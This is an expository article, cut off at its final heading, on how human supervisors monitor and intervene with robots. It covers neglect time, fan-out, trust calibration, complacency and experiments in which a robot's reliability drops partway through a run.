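# How human supervisors and robots adapt to each other: monitoring, commands and their effect on the robot's work

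## Supervising a robot: the quantities and the feedback loop

In supervisory control, a person gives a robot goals, monitors its progress and steps in when something seems wrong, while the robot handles its own movements in between. This arrangement lies between remote driving, where the person steers the whole time, and full autonomy, where nobody needs to watch. People supervise search robots in damaged buildings this way, as well as drone swarms, driverless taxis and, lately, software agents that write code. The supervisor's attention is usually the scarce resource, because she has other robots or other work to see to. How often she checks on a robot and instructs it therefore depends on how well she thinks it is doing. Her checks and instructions can then change the robot's working conditions.

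### Once round the loop

In a simple case, one operator sends one search robot down a corridor to inspect the room at the far end, and follows it on a map and through its camera. Two thirds of the way along, the robot stops, turns round and drives back, and nothing on her screen explains why. She had been checking the robot about once a minute. Now she looks every few seconds, and after the third look she orders it down the corridor again. Her command replaces the robot's goal, so the robot abandons its route, computes a new one and sets off again. What she sees it do next is partly the result of her own command.

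Two rates describe the operator's side of the feedback loop. The monitoring rate is how often, or for what share of the time, she looks at a robot or its display. The command rate is the number of instructions she gives per unit of time, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The robot's behaviour affects both rates, and the rates affect the robot's task conditions: its goals, its position, the time it has undisturbed and, in a swarm, its connections to other robots. Changes in these conditions lead to new behaviour, which the operator then judges.

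An experiment can measure one direction of the feedback loop without the other. If the experimenter scripts a robot's failures in advance, the results may show clearly how failures change the operator's monitoring, but not how her monitoring affects the robot, because the failures happen whatever she does.

Whether the loop settles or runs away depends on what the command does. If the robot had lost its place, her order corrects this, the search goes well and she gradually returns to one glance a minute. This is a balancing loop, which counteracts the change that started it. But if rubble blocks the corridor at a spot the camera doesn't show, the robot drives back to the rubble and turns round again. It now looks even worse than before, so she sends another order. This is a reinforcing loop, which enlarges the change.

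Reinforcing loops can also operate without any dramatic event. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, describes two. People may seldom check automation they trust highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. They tend not to use automation they distrust, so they learn little that might change their minds. The timing of commands also matters, because some robot swarms do better when the operator waits before giving the next one, a property researchers call neglect benevolence.

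### Three senses of "unclear"

The robot's turn in the corridor could have puzzled the operator for different reasons. If its estimate of its own position had drifted and it was heading for the wrong place, its behaviour was unreliable, meaning that it was failing at the task. If its range-finder had detected the rubble and it was going round another way, the behaviour was merely unexpected, since it worked but not as she had foreseen. Behaviour is opaque when she cannot see the robot's state at all, for instance because the display shows neither the planned route nor the reason for leaving it. She then cannot tell whether the turn is a failure or a detour.

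The distinction matters because people respond to more than failure itself. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error, and that people go on relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A gap between what the operator expects and what the machine does can undermine trust even when the machine performs well. They also point out that an automatic pump controller becomes opaque to an operator who switches it off and runs the pump herself, because she can no longer watch it work. This may be one reason trust does not recover fully after the automation improves.

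A robot can also seem to be making progress when it is heading for trouble. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), describe a robot that scores well on its own measure of progress because it is closing rapidly on its target, but is driving into a cul-de-sac and will have to back out. Users in their experiments often spotted such dead ends and intervened before the robot detected a problem. An intervention with no visible failure before it is therefore weak evidence that the operator is nervous, since she may have seen a problem that the robot had not yet detected.

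Lowering a robot's success rate therefore tests only one sense of "unclear", and the result may not apply to a robot that works well but looks odd.

### What operators do, and what studies count

Looking at a robot takes the operator's attention but doesn't affect what the robot does. A command changes what the robot does next. Many commands are routine, such as sending an idle robot to the next room. An intervention is a command or takeover that interrupts or redirects what the robot was doing on its own, as the order in the corridor did.

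Operators can also switch the autonomy mode, which changes how much the robot decides for itself until somebody switches it back. Teleoperation, which gives the robot the least autonomy, means driving it by hand, usually with a joystick. Because the joystick sends a continuous stream of commands, minutes at the controls are a better measure than the number of commands.

An operator's command rate can fall while her control over the robot increases. For example, an operator who gives up on a robot's route planning and steers with a joystick stops issuing waypoints, the map positions that the robot drives to in turn. A log of waypoints would show her command rate falling to zero, even though she had taken full control of the robot's movement.

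Studies differ in which of these they record, and some label the result "trust". The survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an experiment in which operators could switch a robot between manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes while the experimenters varied its reliability. The experimenters used the time spent in each mode as their measure of trust, although they had observed only which modes operators chose and for how long. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) concerns robots that can also take control and change the autonomy level themselves, so a count of switches alone would mix the operator's decisions with the robot's.

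### Trust, calibration and workload

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. They call trust an attitude to distinguish it from reliance, which is a behaviour and also depends on other factors. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

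Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a robot and what the robot can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's capability. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of capability, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* (2019), a short project description, explains both errors in terms of time. An operator who trusts the machine too much lets it run too long without stepping in, and one who trusts it too little spends so long supervising it that her other tasks suffer.

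Trust is hard to keep well calibrated because it lags behind changes in the robot's perceived performance, a delay that modellers have described with an equation. An operator may keep checking a repaired robot as often as she did when it was broken, or keep neglecting one that has just begun to fail.

Workload is the demand a task makes on the operator. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand and time pressure. Workload affects both rates independently of trust, so a busy operator may hardly look at a robot she thoroughly distrusts.

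### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

How much a change in the operator's habits harms the robot's performance depends on how long the robot can manage alone. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define neglect time (NT) as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the expected time the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. The designer picks the threshold, so a robot has a longer neglect time if its owner accepts worse work.

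Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots that one person can serve:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT

While one robot runs alone for NT seconds, the operator can make NT / IT visits to other robots, so she can supervise NT / IT + 1 robots in total. The inverse, IT / (NT + IT), is the share of her time that a single robot takes. Crandall and colleagues use this share to estimate workload, noting that the estimate holds only to the extent that time spent predicts workload.

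To measure these quantities, they asked 40 students to guide simulated robots through mazes. Some students steered with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles on its own, some told the robot what to do at the next intersection, and some gave it a list of waypoints. A student could attend to a robot for as long as she liked, but the computer then kept her away from it for a set period, which was chosen at random in the intersection and waypoint schemes. During that time she did arithmetic or controlled a second robot. After 30 seconds of neglect, the waypoint robots were still working at about 40% of capacity, while the others were at or near zero.

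In a test with eight students and a real robot in a condemned building, the robot's performance again declined less under neglect with the waypoint scheme than with the intersection scheme. Peak performance was higher with the intersection scheme, largely because the robot could not determine its position precisely and so misplaced some waypoints.

The computer decided how long each robot ran alone, so the fall in performance cannot have come from students choosing to neglect the robots that were doing well. The experiment is good evidence about part of the second link, how time without attention affects a robot's work. It provides no evidence about the first link, because a worried student could not return to a robot early.

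Now let her come back early. Take a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15. Then (60 + 15) / 15 = 5, so one operator can serve five such robots, each taking 20% of her time. Give the same robots to an operator whose doubts make her return to each after 30 seconds, and the sum becomes (30 + 15) / 15 = 3. She can serve two fewer, though nothing about the machines has changed. Each of her three robots gets a visit every 45 seconds instead of every 75, or 80 an hour against 48. (The loss may be smaller in practice, since a robot that has had less time to go wrong may need less putting right. If the visits shrink to 10 seconds, she can serve four.)

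The 60 seconds describe the robot in its surroundings, and the 30 also take this operator into account. Olsen and Goodrich had already proposed measuring both, either by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing it until it stops being effective, or by timing real use from one instruction until performance drops or the user gives another. They observed that users who distrust a robot "intervene much sooner", and said the effect of trust needed further study.

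What she does when she returns also matters. If she only looks at each robot for 5 seconds halfway through its minute alone and leaves it running, each robot now takes 20 seconds of her attention in every 75. That gives a fan-out of 3.75, or three whole robots. She has lost the same two robots as the operator who gives new orders at every visit, but her robots still run for their full minute without interruption.

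If she instead keeps all five robots and visits one of them a second time on each round, for another 15 seconds, the round grows from 75 seconds to 90. The other four then wait 75 seconds between visits, 15 seconds longer than their neglect time. Their performance falls below the threshold because she was attending to other robots. If she reads that as further proof that the robots are unreliable, the feedback loop becomes reinforcing.

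The formula gives an upper bound under optimistic assumptions. It treats the robots as identical and independent. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula also assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. In practice, an operator needs a moment to work out what a robot has been doing, and the robot's performance may keep falling in the meantime.

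People also change their methods under pressure. Crandall and colleagues had 24 people manage three robots each, and the researchers' predictions matched the results well in simple mazes. In complex mazes, some teams that relied mainly on the intersection scheme finished much faster than predicted. Their operators had parked robots in different regions, ignored them and waited for a target to appear nearby.

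The formula also does not apply when one command directs many machines. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one person controlled 174 air and ground vehicles in a November 2021 field experiment, using high-level commands to the swarm instead of attending to vehicles one by one.

### Trust, intervention and which causes which

A correlation between distrust of a robot and frequent intervention doesn't show whether either causes the other. Suppose a researcher asks forty operators how far they trust a robot, counts their interventions and finds that the distrustful ones intervene more. Distrust could be making them intervene. Intervening could also be making them distrustful, because an operator who takes over sees less of what the robot can do by itself, and sees worse results if her commands disturb it. It is also possible that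 neither affects the other, since a robot that keeps getting stuck lowers trust and needs rescuing even by an operator who trusts it completely.

Other causes make the count even harder to interpret. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and exploration, in which people knowingly accept worse performance to learn how a system behaves. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, a 2026 comparison of chatbots and dashboards in industrial tasks, also treats reliance as depending on factors besides trust, including task difficulty and the person's confidence.

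*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the literature and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Trust may still affect how each operator monitors the robot. One operator may habitually look every ten seconds and another every minute, and both may double their rate after a failure that lowers their trust. Comparing the two operators with each other would miss this effect.

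Questionnaires can show a clearer link between trust and reliance. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising a robot, median reported reliance rose gradually with reported trust. Answers varied more at low trust, where people still reported some reliance. However, both measures are survey responses, and people who have just rated their trust in a robot highly may well rate their reliance on it highly too.

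Random assignment helps with part of this problem. An experimenter who varies the robot's reliability at random can show that its behaviour changes how often the operator looks at it or sends it commands. To show that this effect works through trust, she has to change trust without changing the robot. Lee and See cite a 1995 experiment that did roughly this with alarms. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after they have met false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowing without any change to the alarms themselves. Answering an alarm is much simpler than supervising a robot, though, and the experiment leaves open how far gossip would change an operator's monitoring or commands.

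## How often people look: dials, search feeds and robot displays

An operator who only watches a robot still has to decide when to look next. Researchers studied that choice with instrument dials in the 1960s, and later with simulated factories and search feeds. In nearly all of these studies, the display behaves the same whether or not anyone is looking at it, so the experiments mainly test the first link.

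### How fast a pointer moves

In 1964 John Senders used the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, from communications engineering, to predict how often a person needs to look at an instrument. A pointer's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency in its movement, in cycles per second (Hz). Reconstructing that movement from separate readings takes at least 2W readings per second. With fewer readings, a fast swing can look like a slow drift.

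Senders tried the rule on five undergraduates who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, as Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter recount in *Visual sampling processes revisited* (2018). The students pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, and a camera filmed their eyes. Three minutes of film from each hour gave a nearly straight line (r = 0.98):

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

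| Bandwidth of dial (Hz) | Looks per second required (2W) | Longest gap between looks | Looks per second on Senders's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 6.3 s | 0.25 |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 3.1 s | 0.44 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.6 s | 0.83 |
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.8 s | 1.61 |
| All four | 2.40 | | 3.13 |

The students looked at the slowest dial about 50% more often than the theorem requires, and at the fastest about 25% more often. They moved to a new dial about three times a second, which left no time for other work.

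With six dials instead of four, the close fit no longer held. The line for the five high-school students who watched them flattened to 0.18 + 0.61W looks per second. They looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) about 0.20 times a second, three times as often as necessary, and at the fastest (0.48 Hz) about 0.47 times, half as often as necessary. Senders thought the students might be forgetting the slow pointers' positions. He also noted that someone who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W looks per second. But, as Eisma and colleagues point out, that can't explain why the slopes for four and six dials differed so much.

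Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 Delft students, seven 90-second videos and a modern eye tracker. The students' glance rates correlated at 0.99 with those of Senders's observers. This is a little surprising, because Senders had trained his observers for at least ten hours on the theory that they had to learn each dial's bandwidth, whereas the students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial.

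The students seem to have managed this by responding to the pointers' position and speed. Eye tracking showed that they were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast movement also drew their eyes, even to a dial whose pointer usually moved slowly. Senders had suspected something like this, but his films didn't record where the pointers were at each moment. Eisma and colleagues call this conditional sampling, meaning that what a pointer is doing now, perhaps glimpsed from the corner of the eye, affects when the person looks at it again.

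Layout also mattered. The slope was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen and 0.44 when they were at the outer edges. Rearranging an operator's screen can therefore change her monitoring rate.

An operator who looks at a robot more often doesn't necessarily distrust it. A robot moving through a cluttered room changes its situation faster than one crossing an empty car park, so an attentive operator will look at it more often even if both work perfectly. Studies of dials have had a similar problem. In a 1950 study of 40 pilots, frequent looks at an instrument were taken as a sign of its importance. Neville Moray later objected that those instruments may simply have had fast-moving pointers, but nobody could check because the pointer readings had not been recorded. Similarly, if a robot study logs the operator's gaze but not the robot's movements, nobody can check whether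 the operator looked often because the robot's situation was changing quickly.

### Trust and the reliability of the machine

Dials don't act, so people can't trust or distrust them as they might a robot. The classic experiments on trust and monitoring used a simulated automated factory instead. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators supervised the plant and could leave the automation in control or run it by hand. According to *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020), the plant was a semi-automatic milk pasteuriser, and participants filled in questionnaires about their trust after each session.

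The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it and the more they used it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's performance. An operator may therefore start watching a machine more closely even though its results have not worsened.

This finding is famous, but how widely it holds is less certain. Lee repeated the pasteuriser tasks, first with 12 male students, and contradicted Muir and Moray on how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that trust depended first on faith in the machine's future performance and only later on its dependability and predictability. In Lee's experiments, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. This disagreement is about where trust comes from and does not affect the link between trust and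 monitoring.

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues had participants do three computer tasks at once for 90 minutes while automation handled one of them at one of four levels of reliability. As the session went on, people spent more and more time looking at the automated task if the automation was always wrong (0% reliability), and less and less if it was always right (100%). In the version where the automation ran without a break, greater trust was also associated with less looking.

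However, a machine that always fails is as predictable as one that never does, so puzzlement can't explain the rise at 0%. People probably learned that they had to watch that task themselves. The experiment shows that people adjust how often they look according to a machine's record. It is weaker evidence about a robot whose behaviour is unexpected or opaque, because the operator has no settled record to go by.

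Some participants took over the task by hand in scheduled sessions. Their looking habits changed in the same directions as the other participants', but much less. Doing the job now and then seems to have kept their monitoring steadier, which matters for the argument over complacency below.

People don't always pay the most attention to the least reliable machine, though. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each watched three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention about equally, and reliability made little difference to how well they caught failures. The study concludes that people monitoring several automated displays tend by default to trust or distrust the system as a whole. Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread less widely, from one function to another within the same component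 but not to an independent component.

The two results may be compatible. People could easily see three similar displays on one screen as one system, but they don't see a pump and a heater that way. A spread from 70% to 95% is also much harder to learn from experience than the difference between always wrong and always right. If operators treat a team of robots as one system, they look at the unreliable robot too rarely and at the others more than necessary. A researcher who averages the operator's looks over the whole team can't detect this.

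### One miss in forty minutes

The automation in most laboratory studies fails far more often than people would accept in a machine they rely on. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) came closer to real conditions. At the US Naval Research Laboratory, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The automation made only two errors per session, one miss and one false alarm.

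Only 34% of participants, about 25 people, identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. About twice as many people overlooked the miss as the false alarm. The 2019 experiment with three displays found a ratio of about 2.5, and high workload made detection even worse in that study. This is probably because a false alarm gives the operator something to check, whereas a miss, such as reporting a room clear after overlooking a casualty, leaves the display looking normal.

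Those who noticed the failures had looked at the centre feed for longer at a time and switched to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of looks in the two minutes centred on it. Active scanning may have helped them catch it, but half of those two minutes came after the error, so catching it may also have led them to look around more. Both probably happened to some extent.

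More worryingly, over the same 40 minutes with the same automation, trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who didn't. If people who miss failures then look less often, as the earlier studies suggest they will, they are more likely to miss the next one too. That would be the reinforcing loop Lee and See described, though the experiment shows only the step from overlooking a failure to trusting the automation more.

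### Robots on a map, with and without alerts

A machine can help by signalling when it needs attention. At Aalborg University in Denmark, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, had novices supervise simulated robots that could do little but follow planned routes on a map. Every five seconds the program picked a robot at random and sent it 15 degrees off its route. Six seconds later the robot either stopped or returned to its route on its own, unless the participant had already redirected it.

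Each participant did four rounds of two and a half minutes, with three robots or six, and with alerts on or off. An alert was an orange icon beside the robot's name in a list at the side of the map. A red icon appeared when a robot stopped completely, whether alerts were on or off. Participants earned points for keeping robots on their routes. The researchers recruited 22 people but left one out of the analysis because that person preferred to watch and never stepped in.

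With alerts on, people corrected straying robots about two seconds sooner when they supervised six robots and about one second sooner when they supervised three. With six robots, the median number that stopped completely was two without alerts and zero with them.

The alerts also changed where people looked. More than half the participants said that with alerts on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back and watched the list for everything else. One had begun by following the robots themselves, then found it "much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Six still preferred the map. These accounts come from interviews, not eye tracking, so they show which way attention moved but not by how much.

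Some participants also said they lost track of the other robots. Whether that matters depends on how reliable the alerts are. In this simulation the icons showed each robot's programmed state, so a participant who watched only the icons missed very little. Alerts on a real robot can miss problems, whether they follow fixed rules or, as in some recent systems, the robot learns them from operators' past interventions. An operator who has stopped looking at the map has no other way to notice a failure that triggers no alert, and the Naval Research Laboratory's results suggest most people would overlook it.

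Alerts also make the monitoring rate harder to interpret. One glance at the list covers all six robots, so an operator who rarely looks at an individual robot may still be well informed about it. If she looks at the map less often after alerts arrive, that is not evidence that she has grown careless.

The Aalborg experiment also offers some evidence on the second link, because its participants could act on what they saw. Seventeen of the 21 said they tried to redirect straying robots themselves instead of waiting. The median share of recoveries that the robots made on their own was zero in three of the four conditions. It was 18% in the fourth, with six robots and no alerts, when people were slowest to react. Because people usually stepped in quickly, they had little chance to learn that the robots could recover on their own. One participant said that seeing robots return by themselves had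 increased their trust.

Participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six of them than when there were three. But the researchers kept the total number of deviations the same, so each robot deviated half as often in the group of six. One participant mentioned this difference, and it may explain the higher ratings even if the robots' recoveries had no effect.

### Complacency or sensible sampling?

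A person who watches a reliable machine less and less and then overlooks its one failure can seem complacent. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) class overreliance on automation as misuse and list monitoring failures among its results. The experiments above support this view, since looking time fell steadily when the automation was perfect, and two thirds of the people watching a nearly perfect system overlooked its only miss. In a real search, the missed target could be a casualty. People now make the same criticism of programmers who approve a coding agent's requests out of habit.

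Looking takes time from other work. Jaime Carbonell's 1960s model, which Eisma and colleagues summarise, treats instruments as competing for a person's attention. The person should look at whichever instrument currently carries the greatest risk, meaning the chance that its reading has gone out of bounds multiplied by how serious that would be. The chance grows with the time since the last look. On this view, people should look less often at a machine that seldom fails.

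How many fewer? Suppose faults occur at random at a rate of λ per second, and each one lasts until the operator looks. Each second of an unnoticed fault costs k, and each look costs c. If she looks every T seconds, a fault waits T/2 on average before she finds it, so her total cost per second is

c/T + λkT/2

This is smallest when T = √(2c/λk). With c and k both set to 1, the best interval between looks is about 35 seconds for a machine that fails once in 10 minutes and about 110 seconds for one that fails once in 100 minutes. A tenfold improvement in reliability therefore justifies about a third as many looks, and an operator who cuts her looks to a tenth is checking too rarely. If each fault also becomes ten times as harmful, the ideal interval returns to 35 seconds, and even cutting looks to a third is too much.

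So a fall in monitoring is complacency only if the person looks less often than they should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to work out how often a person should look in a flight simulation where automation handles one of several tasks. It found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the calculation above. Senders's rule would lead to the same conclusion, because anyone who wants to follow a display that can change quickly has to look at it often, even if the automation usually works. The disagreement is about whether the operator's job is to follow everything the machine does or only to catch the faults that matter.

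Even with that stricter standard, the model did not show that the participants were complacent. Those with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. If complacency had caused their poor monitoring, one would expect it to get worse.

Overlooked failures don't prove complacency either, since people miss some events simply because they have several things to watch. The Delft students had no automation to rely on and no task except watching six dials, yet they responded within half a second to only about half of the threshold crossings.

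Detection can also decline without a careless attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) used a computer model built from simple connected units to reproduce both the basic complacency effect and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time. The second result fits the steadier looking that Avril and colleagues observed when people had planned turns at the task. Because a simple network can show the complacency effect, ordinary adjustment to experience may be enough to produce it in people.

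Still, an operator can time her checks well only if she has a good idea of how often the machine fails, and she has to get that idea from what she has seen. Suppose faults arrive at random, once every 30 minutes on average. About one 90-minute session in twenty will contain none, and an operator who sits through it has good reason to think the machine is more reliable than it is. She will also underestimate the fault rate if she overlooks faults that do occur, as most people in the Naval Research Laboratory study did with the miss. She may then check much too rarely, even if her timing suits the fault rate she assumes. Showing her, after each shift, the failures she didn't see would probably help more than telling her to concentrate harder.

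## Taking back control when a robot's reliability drops

An operator who notices a failure must decide whether to leave the robot in charge. Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Aaron Steinfeld of Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues studied that decision in experiments published in 2012 and 2013. People operated a real robot remotely and could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive. The experimenters made the robot less reliable at chosen points along the way.

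### The slalom course

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, used a slalom course. Participants had to pass each gate on the correct side, avoid obstacles and finish as quickly as possible while doing other tasks. The robot had two modes, described in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012). It drove itself in autonomous mode, while in shared mode the participant drove with some protection against collisions.

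The experimenters had programmed the robot to sometimes turn the wrong way. They also kept the workload high, so that people needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. Anyone who switched to shared mode to prevent wrong turns had less attention left for everything else.

The robot's reliability dropped early, in the middle or late in a run. After each wrong turn, an audio message told the participant how many there had been so far and what they would cost. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each run. Because the experimenters had fixed in advance where the drops would happen, the results are good evidence on the first link.

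The drops changed how often people switched modes and when. They also affected trust and how well people thought they themselves had done. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), counted the switches in a follow-up analysis of the same data:

| When reliability dropped | Mode switches | Switches that followed a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
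| Middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

People switched most when the drop came in the middle, nearly twice as often as when it came late. A late drop may leave little time to take over and then hand control back. Many of these 400 switches returned control to the robot, because there were only two modes and a person who had taken over had to hand control back before taking over again.

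The results on timing are hard to reconcile. People took twice as long to leave the autonomous mode when reliability dropped midway through the course as when it dropped early, perhaps because they had already watched the robot do well for half the course. But when Kaniarasu and colleagues looked only at switches that followed a warning, reactions were slowest in the runs with an early drop. They concluded that people took longer to recognise a drop near the start. The second result deserves less weight because it comes from at most 39 switches, divided among three timings and two directions.

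### Early losses that the questionnaire missed

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues reported an experiment suggesting that early drops in a robot's reliability damage trust more than late ones. They asked people about their trust during the run as well as after it, and found that the questionnaire at the end had masked the loss of trust from early drops. In the previous experiment's 2012 ratings, errors late in a session had damaged trust more than errors at the beginning, according to the summary by Morales, Carter and colleagues in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (2019).

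According to Yanco's lecture slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, twelve people took part in the basic version. Their secondary tasks included reporting their trust and a camera-placement task. Their pay depended on time, collisions, wrong turns and the secondary tasks.

A made-up example shows how a questionnaire at the end of a run and a running record of trust can disagree. Suppose a run lasts ten minutes and a participant's trust starts at 8 out of 10. When the robot fails, her trust falls to 4, then rises by half a point a minute. If the failure comes at minute 2, her trust is back to 8 by the end, and the questionnaire shows no loss. If it comes at minute 8, she reports 5. But her average trust over the whole run is 6.4 with the early failure and 7.3 with the late one. The late failure therefore looks worse on the questionnaire but less harmful in the running record, even though she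 reacted to both failures in the same way.

Yanco's slides plot real-time trust as the area under the trust curve, so an early loss of trust counts for longer than a late one. In the 2013 result, early failures may therefore lower the total without reducing trust more than late failures do when they happen. The total may still be the better guide to an operator's behaviour, since she makes decisions throughout the run.

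The slow climb in the example is trust inertia, which Desai and colleagues also found in 2013, after research on industrial automation had found something similar. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes an experiment with continual faults in which trust took six trials to reach its lowest point, then gradually recovered despite the faults.

Mason and colleagues may have seen the same lag in people's behaviour. Their 12 participants drove a small robot through a maze while it displayed directions that an experimenter was secretly choosing. One group first received perfect directions, then directions that led to a dead end or an endless loop, and all but one person followed the bad directions faithfully. More people strayed in the next run, when the directions were merely roundabout, so it seems that they started to act on their distrust one run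 late. But the bad route initially headed towards the goal and the roundabout one away from it, so the layout of the maze could also explain the difference.

People are slow to revise their opinion of a robot's reliability, and they may also form it quickly. In an experiment with a simulated robot, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants judged reliability before they had enough evidence for a confident judgment. A robot that takes the right turn 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of at least one wrong turn at its first three gates. An operator who decides after those three gates that the robot is unreliable may drive by hand for the next ten.

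While the supervisor drives the robot herself, she can't see whether its reliability has recovered, so distrust and disuse can reinforce each other, as Lee and See described. Lewis and colleagues report that, once trust has fallen, people take longer to go back to automation when the risk is high.

### A display that changed switching but not trust

Another 16 people drove with on-screen indicators of the robot's confidence. Eight saw what Yanco calls semantic indicators and eight saw non-semantic ones. Their reported trust did not differ from that of the 12 people who had no indicators, but they divided the driving between themselves and the robot better, switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Desai and colleagues concluded that the feedback had changed people's control choices independently of trust.

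A display can change how often operators switch control without changing their trust in the robot, so the robot's behaviour may affect intervention by some route other than trust. When the indicator falls before a gate, the operator learns something about that gate. She can take over for ten seconds and hand control back without thinking any worse of the robot. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) lists takeovers and handovers among earlier measures of trust. Using them that way could therefore have suggested a loss of trust that the people with indicators didn't report.

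An age difference between the groups weakens this finding. The people without indicators had a mean age of 37, and those with indicators a mean age of 22. In Mason and colleagues' maze study, older participants trusted robots less (r = −0.61, with only 12 people). If that holds more widely, the younger group may have started with more trust, and the indicators may have lowered it to the other group's level. That drop in trust could then explain the extra switching. Samples of 12 and 16 are also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

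The team's accounts don't quite agree either. Status feedback "can improve trust", according to a summary of the project's outcomes on Grantome, a website that lists research grants. Even if this is right, trust can't be the whole explanation, because higher trust would normally lead people to take over less, and they switched more.

What the operator can see of the robot's surroundings also affects whether the operator or the robot drives. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*, found that people who understood the situation poorly used autonomy more, and that their performance fell even when the automation was working reliably. The summary on Grantome adds that poorer awareness raised their trust. Trust may well be part of how this effect works, but the effect starts with the operator's view, not the robot's behavior.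 A low rate of intervention can therefore mean that the robot is doing well or that the operator can't see enough to drive.

Yanco advises showing the feedback only when the robot is failing, as an alert rather than a constant display. This might reduce the extra workload, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Warnings and the operator's own actions

Kaniarasu and colleagues tried two measures that a robot could use to detect falling trust without a questionnaire. One was how long a person took to change modes after the latest warning, and the other was how many warnings the person had heard since last changing modes.

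People who had received more warnings responded more slowly to the latest one (r = 0.475). They also reported less trust in the robot (r = −0.40), yet spent more of the run in autonomous mode (r = 0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people stop paying attention to repeated alarms. The researchers also propose that people used autonomous mode heavily despite their distrust because they couldn't tell the robot's failures from their own, and so settled for the easier mode.

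The correlations could also arise because the warning count returns to zero at every switch, so anyone who switches rarely builds up a high count. A participant absorbed in a secondary task would leave a failing robot in autonomous mode, collect several warnings and react late to the last of them, even if repetition had no effect on her. The correlations don't show whether the repeated warnings or the slow reactions came first. They also cover only people who switched after a warning, and about nine in ten switches didn't follow one, so a robot that relied on these signs would miss most of its operator's switches.

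People on the slalom course used the robot heavily despite trusting it little, whereas in Muir and Moray's pasteuriser study, people used the automation more when they trusted it more. On the slalom course, people were short of time and their pay was at stake, so they may have kept using a robot they distrusted because driving it themselves would have left them worse off.

In their 2012 analysis, Desai and colleagues used a regression to compare many possible influences on trust. Participants' own actions were more strongly tied to trust than the robot's performance was. An operator who takes over may see having to step in as evidence that the robot performs poorly.

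In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), people supervised a robot's collection task while doing a tracking task. Their mean trust rating was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help, 6.6 after it failed and 6.17 after they interrupted it themselves. The interruptions themselves may not have lowered trust, because people probably interrupt robots they already doubt. An experimenter could check by making some participants take over at random moments.

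People's confidence in their own ability may also affect when they take back control. Lewis and colleagues describe early work in which people used automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and took manual control when they trusted themselves more. A later study with a higher level of automation didn't find this.

### When people stay out of the way

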